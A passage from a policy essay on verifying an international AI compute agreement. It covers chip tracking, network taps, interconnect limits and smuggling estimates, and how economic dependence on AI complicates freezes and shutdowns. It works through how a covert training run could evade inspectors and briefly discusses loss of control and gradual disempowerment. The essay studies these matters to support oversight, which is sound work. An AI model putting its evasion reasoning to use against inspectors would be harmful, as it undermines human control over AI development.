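| Inspect data centres | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | What the chips are doing | High | The methods exist, but no agreement gives access |
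| Check the computation | Whether chips are training a model or running an approved one | Anything on hidden chips | High, unless the equipment protects secrets | Prototypes and designs |
| Use intelligence and whistleblowers | That a secret site or project exists | Projects that keep their secrets | Low for satellites, higher for interviews | Yes |

### Counting and locating chips

Auditors would record each AI chip at the factory and follow it to its buyer. Outside groups already attempt a rough version of this. Epoch AI uses customs and production data to estimate which countries have the chips, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total based on chip sales. China's share is much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* described that question as unanswered, despite its importance to American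 export controls. Factory audits would give a firm count of new chips but would not find chips made before the audits began.

Public information is a poor guide to where chips are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists more than 500 large AI systems, yet probably covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Satellites are more useful once analysts know where to look. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s. The estimate depends on the type of chip assumed to be inside, which only a visit could confirm.

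Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers can spread training over several sites. With existing technology, inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave.

A chip could also prove its location remotely. Trusted servers around the world would send it a signal and time the reply, and a fast reply would show that the chip was nearby. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key. This method reveals only a rough location, so it is less intrusive than a visit. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so chips would need better protection against tampering before rival governments could rely on the method.

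### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who count a data center's chips and trace its cables still can't tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. One solution is for the operator to record every job the chips perform and for inspectors to re-run a random sample on a computer that both sides trust. If the records are accurate and permitted jobs take up nearly all the chips' working time, too little time is left for a forbidden training run.

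Inspectors can limit the computing needed by re-running only a random sample of jobs. If they re-run one job in 1,000, a cheat who needs 5,000 forbidden jobs has less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping notice. The hard part is building a computer for these checks that both governments trust with their companies' secrets.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, describes how a country could inspect a data centre's work without seeing the full record of it. Network taps, which are devices on the data centre's cables, would turn the traffic into short codes and give only the codes to the inspecting country. The operator would keep the full record, but if it altered the record, the codes would no longer match. When inspectors asked about a sample, the operator would load the matching records into an isolated computer, which would re-run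 the job and release only an answer in an agreed form.

The draft assumes that neither government trusts the other's chips, so each would supply its own equipment and cross-check the results. Guards and cameras would watch the installation, because no seal is certain to stop a determined state from tampering. The equipment should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved engineering problems, including how to split optical signals without weakening them too much and how to make enough of the devices.

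False alarms are a political problem as well as a technical one. A code might fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error. If governments treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they excused every one, a cheat could blame malfunctions. The draft therefore calls for long testing and an agreed procedure for investigating anomalies.

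A simpler method limits how much data can leave each group of chips. When many groups train one model together, they have to keep exchanging large updates, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. A link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours to carry one update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, but would hardly slow text. Inspectors would not need to see any code, so the method protects secrets well.

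Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* showed that such limits separate training from inference, and engineers at Amodo have built a prototype. The method would weaken if developers found ways to train with much less communication. It might also interfere with some permitted services, such as generating video, which sends out far more data than generating text.

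Some recent chips have a secure mode in which a developer and an evaluator can run agreed code on a private model and a private test, and learn only the result. This would let one country test another's model without seeing its weights. The UN board thinks the mode can already support some checks but may not be secure against every government. Even a secure test is of little use if it fails to measure the dangerous ability.

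### Finding what inspectors are not shown

A secret project can continue elsewhere even if every check at declared sites succeeds. Governments would look for such projects with satellites, intercepted communications, and records of electricity and equipment purchases. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because employees can report on much that instruments miss, including research methods and chip production.

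A large secret project would need engineers, suppliers and guards, any of whom might reveal it, but they might do so too late. Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a defector described it, 17 years after the treaty that banned it. A similar delay in discovering a secret AI project would be far too long.

Governments must also be willing to believe the evidence. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that officials still have to decide whether an anomaly is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and may explain away a finding that embarrasses them. Publishing the evidence, or sharing it with several governments, would make such a finding harder to explain away.

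### How long would the missing parts take?

| Source | What has to be built | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Checks built into hardware that rival states could rely on | From two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible |
| Scher and Thiergart | A secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, then time to install |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) | Checks on AI development and use in data centres | A few years, with serious effort |
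| Astral Codex Ten | Monitoring for Plan A | One to two years |

Most of these estimates come from people who work on verification or support an agreement, so they may be optimistic. They also assume a serious effort, and governments have not publicly begun one on this scale. The two-year estimates from 2024 and 2025 therefore do not mean the equipment will be ready in 2027. Nobody has yet run the most important test, which is to try a complete system against a hostile state.

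Money is probably not the main obstacle. In a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that verification would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts spending on AI infrastructure at close to $1 trillion a year. Access would be much harder to get than funding, because of the same secrecy concerns that make all intrusive inspections difficult.

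Governments could begin with simpler steps while engineers worked on the rest. The UN board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud company checks the notification before supplying the chips. This system would work best for companies that rent their hardware and would do little to constrain a government using its own.

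### How large is a forbidden training run?

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of the estimated size of the run for Grok 4. A cluster of 10,000 H100-class chips, each achieving 40 per cent of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

Including servers and cooling, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the cluster needs about 14 megawatts. This is roughly consistent with real sites. Epoch AI's figures work out to 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent for OpenAI and 2.1 for the less efficient Huawei chips at Horinger.

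The cluster would draw 14 megawatts, enough to supply about 11,000 American homes but less than 2 per cent of what the biggest AI sites draw. Many factories and ordinary data centres use as much, so power consumption alone would not reveal it. The cluster would also contain less than 0.1 per cent of the world's AI chips. Inspectors who looked only for giant data centres would miss it.

The same run could be hidden inside a declared site. It uses about 69 million chip-hours, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s supplies 876 million a year. Inspectors would have to account for at least 92 per cent of the chips' time to rule out the run, and more than 99.9 per cent to rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower cap therefore requires much more accurate checking.

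### Better algorithms

Any fixed cap on training compute weakens as algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this effect as a compute efficiency gain.

Suppose that a certain dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to create today, and a treaty caps training at 10²⁴. The ability will fit under the cap once efficiency has improved 100-fold. Since 2^6.6 is about 100, that takes 6.6 doublings:

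| Time for efficiency to double | Gain per year | Time until the ability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 53 months |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 40 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 27 months |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 20 months |
| 2 months | 64-fold | 13 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's estimate implies that efficiency doubles every eight months, Dario Amodei's implies every six, and the one in *The Price of Progress* (2025) implies every seven and a half. These estimates agree less than they appear to, because Amodei was guessing and *The Price of Progress* measured the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

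MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates much faster progress. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score fell, using models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. Averaged across scores, with weights based on the author's own judgement, the compute needed halved every two months. In the comments, the author preferred the median because it is less sensitive to outliers. Several individual score levels gave falls of 16- to 26-fold a year.

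The MIRI figure may overstate what a secret project could achieve under a treaty. It describes developers catching up with levels that others had already reached, and some probably learned from stronger models' outputs. If a treaty froze the frontier, there would be no stronger new models to imitate. But a secret project could still use existing models and published methods, so the catch-up rate is a better guide for inspectors than the rate for companies at the frontier. A cautious negotiator would assume that a fixed cap could fail within two years.

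Some algorithmic improvements don't help small projects. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers whether the most important improvements save proportionately more compute in large training runs. If they do, a hidden cluster will benefit less than the headline rates of algorithmic progress suggest.

Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but it would soon be too low to enforce. After a 100-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² to block the same ability, and on the assumptions above a single H100 could do that much training in 290 days. Inspectors cannot watch every chip in the world. MIRI's draft treaty therefore also restricts research, although a ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips.

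### Scattered training and released models

Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Two such sites would equal the cluster in the worked example. Developers now have good reasons to use a few huge data centres, but a ban would give anyone cheating a reason to accept the delays of using many smaller ones. Inspectors would then have to cover far more sites, including some that do no frontier work today.

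Limits on data leaving each group of chips would help at declared sites, but not at hidden ones. Scattering a project across many sites also has disadvantages for the cheater, because each additional site needs power, staff and a cover story, and gives intelligence services another chance to find the project.

Released model weights also make compliance harder to verify, because a secret project can start with a strong open-weight model, skip the largest part of the training and spend its compute on improving that model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports growing use of open-weight models that need relatively little compute and so are useful to people with few chips. Inspectors can make sure that a declared data centre runs only approved models, but they can't find every copy on private machines.

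An agreement could forbid further open-weight releases above a certain level of ability. Developers could also keep the weights of their best models inside a few well-guarded data centres and let inspectors monitor all use there. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because it is otherwise very difficult to track every running copy. Neither measure would undo earlier releases, so until an agreement takes effect, each new open-weight model will give a secret project a better starting point.

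### Untracked chips and smuggling

Inspectors would also have to find chips that are already missing from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, they added up the chips missing from legal supply chains, using indictments and press investigations, and estimated how much smuggling those cases had missed. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

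The example run would take less than five days on 660,000 H100s if they were collected in one place. But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal in China, and many may be in ordinary commercial data centres. If China signed an agreement, it could declare the chips, and the United States would probably have to promise not to punish their owners. The smuggling is stronger evidence that American records are incomplete than that China has a secret stockpile for breaking a treaty.

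A hidden stock of chips also matters less as the world builds more. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that global computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a fixed stock falls from 3 per cent of the total to a little over 1 per cent within a year. This helps an agreement that only needs to keep secret projects far behind open ones, but not one that relies on a fixed cap on computation, because the hidden chips can still perform as many operations as before.

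### China's own chips

American officials can ask Nvidia and TSMC for records, but they can't do the same with Huawei or its manufacturer, SMIC. So far, the numbers are small. Epoch AI expects the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, to hold Huawei back:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
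| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | Nearly 3 times | 9 times |

Multiplied, these figures imply that Huawei's output will rise from about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's to about 1 per cent. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more generous estimate. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei. The two estimates are compatible because a die without enough memory is not a working AI chip. If China solved its memory problem, its output of working chips might grow quickly.

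It is less clear how well Chinese chips can train frontier models. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Reuters reported some use of Huawei chips in training DeepSeek V4. Huawei did not specify whether its chips were used for the expensive pre-training or only for later stages.

For verification, the source of China's chips matters as much as the quantity. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s, if Washington allowed their sale in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029, and sees this as a reason not to sell them. But a licensed chip has a paper trail that inspectors can follow, while a chip made in China can be traced only with Chinese help. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, Beijing has told its technology companies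 to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. If this continues, factory audits will need Chinese consent for a growing share of China's chips.

### Does Plan A have ten years?

Plan A estimates that a covert project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage because it could hide so little hardware. According to a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington clear evidence. The median estimate is high, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, because the plan starts in 2029, when there should be far more chips.

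That many H100s could finish the example run in two days. Plan A can tolerate this because it is meant only to keep a covert project well behind the open ones, not to stop it from training models like today's. MIRI's treaty, which caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, would fail completely if anyone had that much hidden hardware.

In a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's review, one author estimated that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and roughly a 10 per cent chance of building AI that surpasses top human experts before 2040. The author thought the deal was much more likely, at around 50 per cent, to collapse or badly weaken by then.

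The ten-year claim depends heavily on slowing the spread of better algorithms. A 30-fold disadvantage disappears after efficiency doubles 4.9 times, which takes 39 months if each doubling takes eight months and 10 months if each takes two. The covert project would then only have caught up to where the leaders stood before the deal, and it would still lack their staff and freedom to work openly. But for the disadvantage to last ten years, the efficiency available to the project could double only about every two years, a third as fast as the slowest estimate above.

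Plan A tries to do this by relying for progress mainly on more chips, which a covert project can't copy. But its open research would include methods that the governments forbid companies to use, and a covert project could read about those methods and try them.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the leftover chips pose little threat over a couple of years but could do "all sorts of things" over decades. He also argued that if a covert project could reach superintelligence within two years on so little hardware, the leading companies would get there in a few months without a deal. This is a good reason to fear the race, but it does not show that inspectors could keep a covert project from succeeding.

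Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that inspectors may also run out of time to catch violations as computing power grows. Plan A would increase the world's AI compute about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that every tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would take a year with the chips of 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed several days to detect a violation would have enough time in 2033 but not in 2040. Davidson would restrict chip production and let algorithms improve slowly, but he admits that better algorithms are more likely to leak to covert projects.

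One objection is that someone may find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. A participant who defended the plan's modelling replied that such a sudden breakthrough is unlikely, because researchers have long tried and failed to build AI that works more like the brain. Their failure is reasonable evidence about what human researchers will find, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI systems do much of the searching.

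The researchers report "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and say that their intuitions differed. One of them stressed that the estimate depends on when the deal begins. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding. If it began after AI had taken over much of the research, a covert project would start with far better tools, and the ten years could shrink considerably.

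## How does reliance on AI in the economy and public life make limits harder?

A government may reject an agreement that would do too much damage at home, even if inspectors could verify compliance. As companies and public services build AI into their work, switching it off becomes much more expensive. Stopping the development of more capable models would do less harm to users, because they could keep the models they have. But by late 2026 American growth relied heavily on spending to build AI, and a halt to development would immediately threaten that spending.

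### Why control gets harder with time

In 1980 the British researcher David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify strict control. By the time the harms are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

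Economists have explained part of the reason. In the 1980s Paul David studied the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. Other economists later disputed whether any rival keyboard was really better, but either way, switching became harder with every typist who trained on QWERTY. W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a model of increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it:

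value to a new user = how well it suits that user + r × number of earlier users

Here r is the benefit that each earlier user adds, for example by creating demand for training and compatible software. Suppose an insurer is choosing between an AI system and a method that relies on staff. Before counting the benefit from earlier users, the staff method is worth 10 to the insurer and the AI system is worth 6. If r is 0.1, then once the AI system has over 40 more users than the staff method, the insurer will choose the AI system anyway, and so will every similar insurer after it, a result Arthur called lock-in.

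The alternative to AI may also disappear. A hospital that uses AI to write patient notes pays to connect it to its records, then hires fewer clerks and lets the old software contract lapse. After a few years, its younger doctors may never have written full notes themselves. Going back would then be much harder than not adopting AI in the first place. This process can begin before the AI works well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have less reason to learn a skill, and firms less reason to teach it, once they expect AI to take it over.

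Regulation since 1980 has worked better than a strict reading of Collingridge would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that regulation often arrives late but catches up. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began cleaning them up. Tighter rules helped to cut estimated annual deaths from coal-fired power stations in the United States from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. The article warns that catching up works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Many harms from AI, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, probably meet that condition, but losing control of a superintelligence would not.

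Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling think his readers neglect. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, limit how entrenched any one of them became, and prefer many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has instead moved towards gigawatt data centres, which make it less flexible but easier to inspect. Following Collingridge's advice about size could therefore make an agreement harder to verify.

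### Who would resist a limit

A new technology usually benefits identifiable people soon, while its harms are often delayed and spread across everyone. Those who benefit therefore have more reason to organise than those who are harmed. For AI, the beneficiaries include developers, chipmakers, cloud companies, their investors and lenders, data-centre builders, and local governments that collect taxes from them. Businesses that have rebuilt their work around AI join this group later.

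Chatham House notes that companies have commercial reasons to oppose capability limits and verification demands. The digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels reportedly rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Governments also have reasons to resist limits. Hickey expects states to build AI into their whole economies because countries that adopt general-purpose technologies widely tend to become more powerful. Countries without frontier developers worry about losing access to American or Chinese models, and Chatham House finds that this has made them less keen on strict rules.

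Dependence creates opponents of AI as well as supporters. Workers who lose their jobs and residents who live beside data centres may want limits even if the economy as a whole is growing. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is taking construction workers and chips from other uses. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and spending on buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. A politician could build a coalition for limits among people harmed in these ways, though they are less organised than the AI industry.

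### How far has dependence gone?

AI is already very widely used. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported in July that the chatbot had close to one billion weekly users, or about one person in eight worldwide, according to internal company data. The figure does not show how many of them would struggle without it.

OpenAI's sales are still small compared with the whole economy. Its annualized revenue of about $50 billion is less than 0.2 per cent of annual US output, and some of it comes from customers abroad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that this figure had not changed in two months and that quarterly results were nearly 20 per cent below the company's own projections. OpenAI also remains far from profitable, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted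 losses widen* (2026).

Investment is much larger. Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026), in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, put expected capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $892 billion in 2026 and $1,131 billion in 2027. A year earlier, analysts had expected $465 billion and $495 billion. They also compare the AI boom with earlier waves of construction in the United States:

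| Construction boom | Average annual investment, share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Railways, 1865–1890 | 2.3% |
| AI, 2022–2029 (partly forecast) | 1.9% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 1.1% |
| Highways, 1956–1973 | 1.1% |
| Canals, 1838–1841 | 0.8% |
| Electrification, 1905–1920 | 0.5% |

This spending has become a major source of American growth. In the third quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4 per cent (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Estimates of AI's share of growth vary widely. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes about 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2 per cent growth over three quarters to AI. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) put AI's share about half as high.

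These estimates depend on how much software and computer spending counts as AI, and on whether economists subtract imported equipment. They also tend to overstate what the country would lose without AI, since some of the workers and money would go to other uses. Even the lower figure is large enough to worry any government facing an election.

Savers and lenders are exposed too. Ten stocks make up 39 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*). If those ten fell by 30 per cent and the rest held steady, the index would lose about 12 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of savers in workplace pension plans run by the investment company Fidelity keep everything in a single fund that invests according to their retirement date. Many of them have probably never chosen to invest in AI, though these funds usually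 also hold bonds, which would soften the loss.

Borrowing has grown even faster. Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), on the Federal Reserve's November financial stability report, puts debt issued for advanced computing at more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt now makes up about 31 per cent of new bonds from financially strong companies outside the finance industry. Some chip designers and cloud companies also invest in their own customers, so trouble at one company could quickly spread to others.

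Dependence on using AI is harder to measure. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI by 2025, but most analyse scans or other narrow data and do not need a frontier model. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Such a low price makes sense if the company expects agencies to find the product hard to give up.

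AI's wider economic benefits have yet to appear in the statistics. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* finds no financial gain from AI among non-tech American companies, and Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* finds no sign of an effect on how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Benefits often lag behind investment, so they may still come. For now, the American economy depends much more on building AI than on using it.

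### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. States funded mainly by oil revenue need their citizens less and often listen to them less.

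If AI did most of the work, companies would no longer need many employees, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits. Officials might rely on AI to draft laws and run public services, and police forces might need fewer human officers, who can refuse orders. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a company that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and a state that did so would fear falling behind other states. Companies could then use their profits to influence politics, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

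Redistribution would solve only part of the problem. If governments paid everyone an income from the profits of AI, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this process.

If this argument is right, public support for an agreement could have less effect over time. Today voters who want limits on AI can strike, withhold campaign donations or vote out a government. A state that no longer needed their work or taxes could ignore them more easily, even if it still held elections.

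*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the conclusion that all of humanity would lose power. People would stop earning wages, but some would still receive income from the companies and data centres they own. Governments could also tax AI income heavily. The more likely result would be extreme concentration of power in a small group. The essay's rough guess is that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what people intend, is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals.

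The essay also argues that the few leaders in charge of AI in the United States and China would notice if they were losing control, and could agree to stop it. Because the change would be gradual, society could understand the problem better as it developed and use advanced AI to respond.

The objection about ownership is strong, since it is hard to see why the owners of AI would let it keep their money. But it should give everyone else little comfort, because a small elite could still negotiate a treaty to protect itself, while the public would have less power to demand one that also protected them. Waiting to respond later faces Collingridge's dilemma, because by then the people who wanted change might have lost the means to force it.

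Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that gradual scenarios include the pressures that would make matters worse but leave out the resistance they would provoke. He expects people to organise against AI, perhaps long before it reaches the abilities they fear, and thinks their reaction could abruptly change AI's course. People still have plenty of power to resist. Income and payroll taxes on individuals provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, so the federal government still depends heavily on people with jobs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the direction of change, the public has more influence over an agreement now than it will after most of those jobs have gone.

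### Freezing AI and switching it off

The claim that dependence on AI makes limits harder covers two very different policies. A shutdown would switch off AI systems that people already use, while a freeze would leave existing models running and only stop developers from building more capable ones.

If 2 per cent of a country's output depends on AI, a shutdown would put about 2 per cent of output at risk. If the share grew to 20 per cent, so would the potential loss. Under a freeze, the country would keep this output at either level and give up only the improvements that better models would have brought.

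Those improvements could still be valuable, and they would be worth more in a country that used AI more. The table assumes that better models would have raised the output of AI-dependent work by 10 per cent a year:

| Share of output that depends on AI | At risk in a shutdown | Lost at once in a freeze | Forgone in the fifth year of a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 12% |

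The losses in the last column are relative to a richer future, and the country would still be no poorer than before. Its economy could also keep growing under a freeze as more people learned to use existing models.

The shutdown figures are only a first approximation. Electricity sales make up a small part of most economies, but a long blackout would stop a much larger share of economic activity. An AI service that processed payments or assigned ambulances could be similarly important. The loss from a shutdown would shrink over time as people returned to older methods, if they still knew how to use them.

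Dependence on deployed AI is therefore a strong reason to expect shutdowns to become harder, but a much weaker reason to expect freezes to. The main problem with delaying a freeze is that the models left running will be more capable. If one of them later proved dangerous, governments would need a shutdown after all, which is the more expensive policy. Shutdowns would also keep getting harder during a freeze, because businesses would continue building the permitted models into their work.

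Growing reliance on AI also complicates enforcement. If hospitals and banks depended on the data centres that Plan A leaves exposed to attack, the threat to destroy those centres would be more frightening, but an attack would do far more harm to civilians and be more likely to start a war. A government might therefore doubt that its rival would carry out the threat.

### Would the distinction survive politics?

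Users would probably accept a freeze much more readily than a shutdown, because a freeze would let them keep the models they already have. People tend to resent a loss more than they resent missing a gain of the same size. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

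Investors would be much harder to satisfy. Share prices already reflect the profits expected from future improvements, so investors would lose money on the day governments announced a freeze. Companies that had borrowed to build data centres for the next generation of models might struggle to repay their loans. Construction would slow, and pension balances would fall. The American economy's dependence on AI comes mostly from building it, and a freeze in late 2026 would disrupt that work.

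How serious this would be depends on how much investment stopped. If the five big cloud companies halved their planned spending for 2026, they would spend $446 billion less, about 1.4 per cent of US output. The loss to the United States would be smaller, because much of the equipment is imported and some of the data centres are abroad. Many sites would still be useful for running existing models. If Baker is right that AI has crowded out other investment, workers and money would also move back into other industries, though too slowly to prevent a painful adjustment.

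A freeze could help some AI companies. If every developer had to stop at the same time, each could cut its spending on research and training without fear that a rival would overtake it. But weaker competitors would reach the same limit, prices would fall, and a company whose value depended on reaching superintelligence would lose most of its appeal to investors.

The boundary between the two policies would also cause disputes. Existing models need updates to fix security flaws and keep up with new laws and medicines. MIRI's draft treaty would permit such updates by allowing small amounts of further training. Companies would press for higher limits on this training, and some updates would make models more capable as well as safer. A freeze that restricted the use of existing models for AI research would take away a tool that developers already rely on, so for them it would partly be a shutdown.

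Negotiators could reduce the damage to investors by announcing limits well in advance and letting companies finish data centres meant to run existing models. This would be easier before companies borrowed another trillion dollars on the assumption that progress would continue. A stock market crash could reduce dependence on the boom without any agreement, but a government facing a recession might then be desperate to revive AI investment.

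### The comparison with fossil fuels

Fossil fuels show how long dependence can delay limits even when the danger is well understood. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that they had confirmed its potential importance two or three decades before it reached the political agenda. People with financial or ideological reasons to oppose limits fabricated much of the later scientific controversy.

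When governments signed a UN climate convention in 1992, transport, heating and industry already ran on coal, oil and gas. Emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 per cent between 1990 and 2024. Countries at the annual UN climate talks did not agree to a text calling for a transition away from fossil fuels until 2023. Fear of rivals made the problem worse. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries, which then included China.

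The comparison with cutting emissions fits a shutdown of AI better than a freeze. To cut emissions, countries had to replace power stations, cars and boilers that people were using. A freeze on AI would leave existing products in place, so it would be closer to a ban on new oil fields that allowed current production to continue. Unlike the phase-out of CFCs, it would also need no substitute technology.

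American air pollution law is some evidence that politicians treat new and existing equipment differently. In the 1970s Congress set strict standards for new power stations but largely exempted old ones. This made the law easier to pass but also gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty stations running longer. Developers under a freeze might similarly get as much as they could from permitted models by giving them more computing power and better software tools. Inspectors would have to watch for dangerous abilities that appeared this way.

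AI is also much younger than the fossil fuel economy was when climate talks began. Most companies that use AI could still do without it, and they can change software faster than a country can replace its power stations. No state yet depends on AI revenue as some do on oil revenue. But dependence on AI is growing much faster than dependence on oil did, which suggests that limits would meet less resistance now than in ten years if reliance keeps growing.

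### A shared interest in reliability

Dependence can also encourage cooperation. Two countries whose banks and hospitals rely on AI would both suffer if a shared flaw made many systems fail at once. They would have reason to exchange warnings, test models before release and agree not to attack certain services.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the successes of risk management, despite accidents such as Chernobyl. Competent organisations run a limited number of nuclear plants or highly standardised aircraft, and they build several layers of protection into equipment and training. Almost everyone accepts the need for strict safety rules, so political arguments are mostly about details. Frontier AI has some of the same advantages, since a few companies train most of the leading models in a few places, but it lacks the long record of minor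 failures that airlines and nuclear operators learned from.

Rivals have cooperated before to avoid a disaster caused by software they relied on. At the end of 1999, Russian officers joined American ones at a base in Colorado in case the year-2000 computer bug produced false warnings of a missile attack. Neither country had to give up any weapons to do this.

A shared interest in reliability supports testing and incident reporting much more than it supports a freeze. A hospital that depends on AI wants fewer errors, and a more capable model may make fewer. Governments might therefore agree on safety standards that make people comfortable using AI more, and that greater use would make any later shutdown more disruptive.

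Governments could limit this effect by requiring essential services to keep a backup. Hospitals could practise working without AI, and payment systems could keep simpler software ready. This would be close to what Collingridge meant by managing entrenchment. Each country would have reason to do it even without a treaty, because backups protect people from ordinary failures. They would also make a shutdown less damaging if one became necessary.

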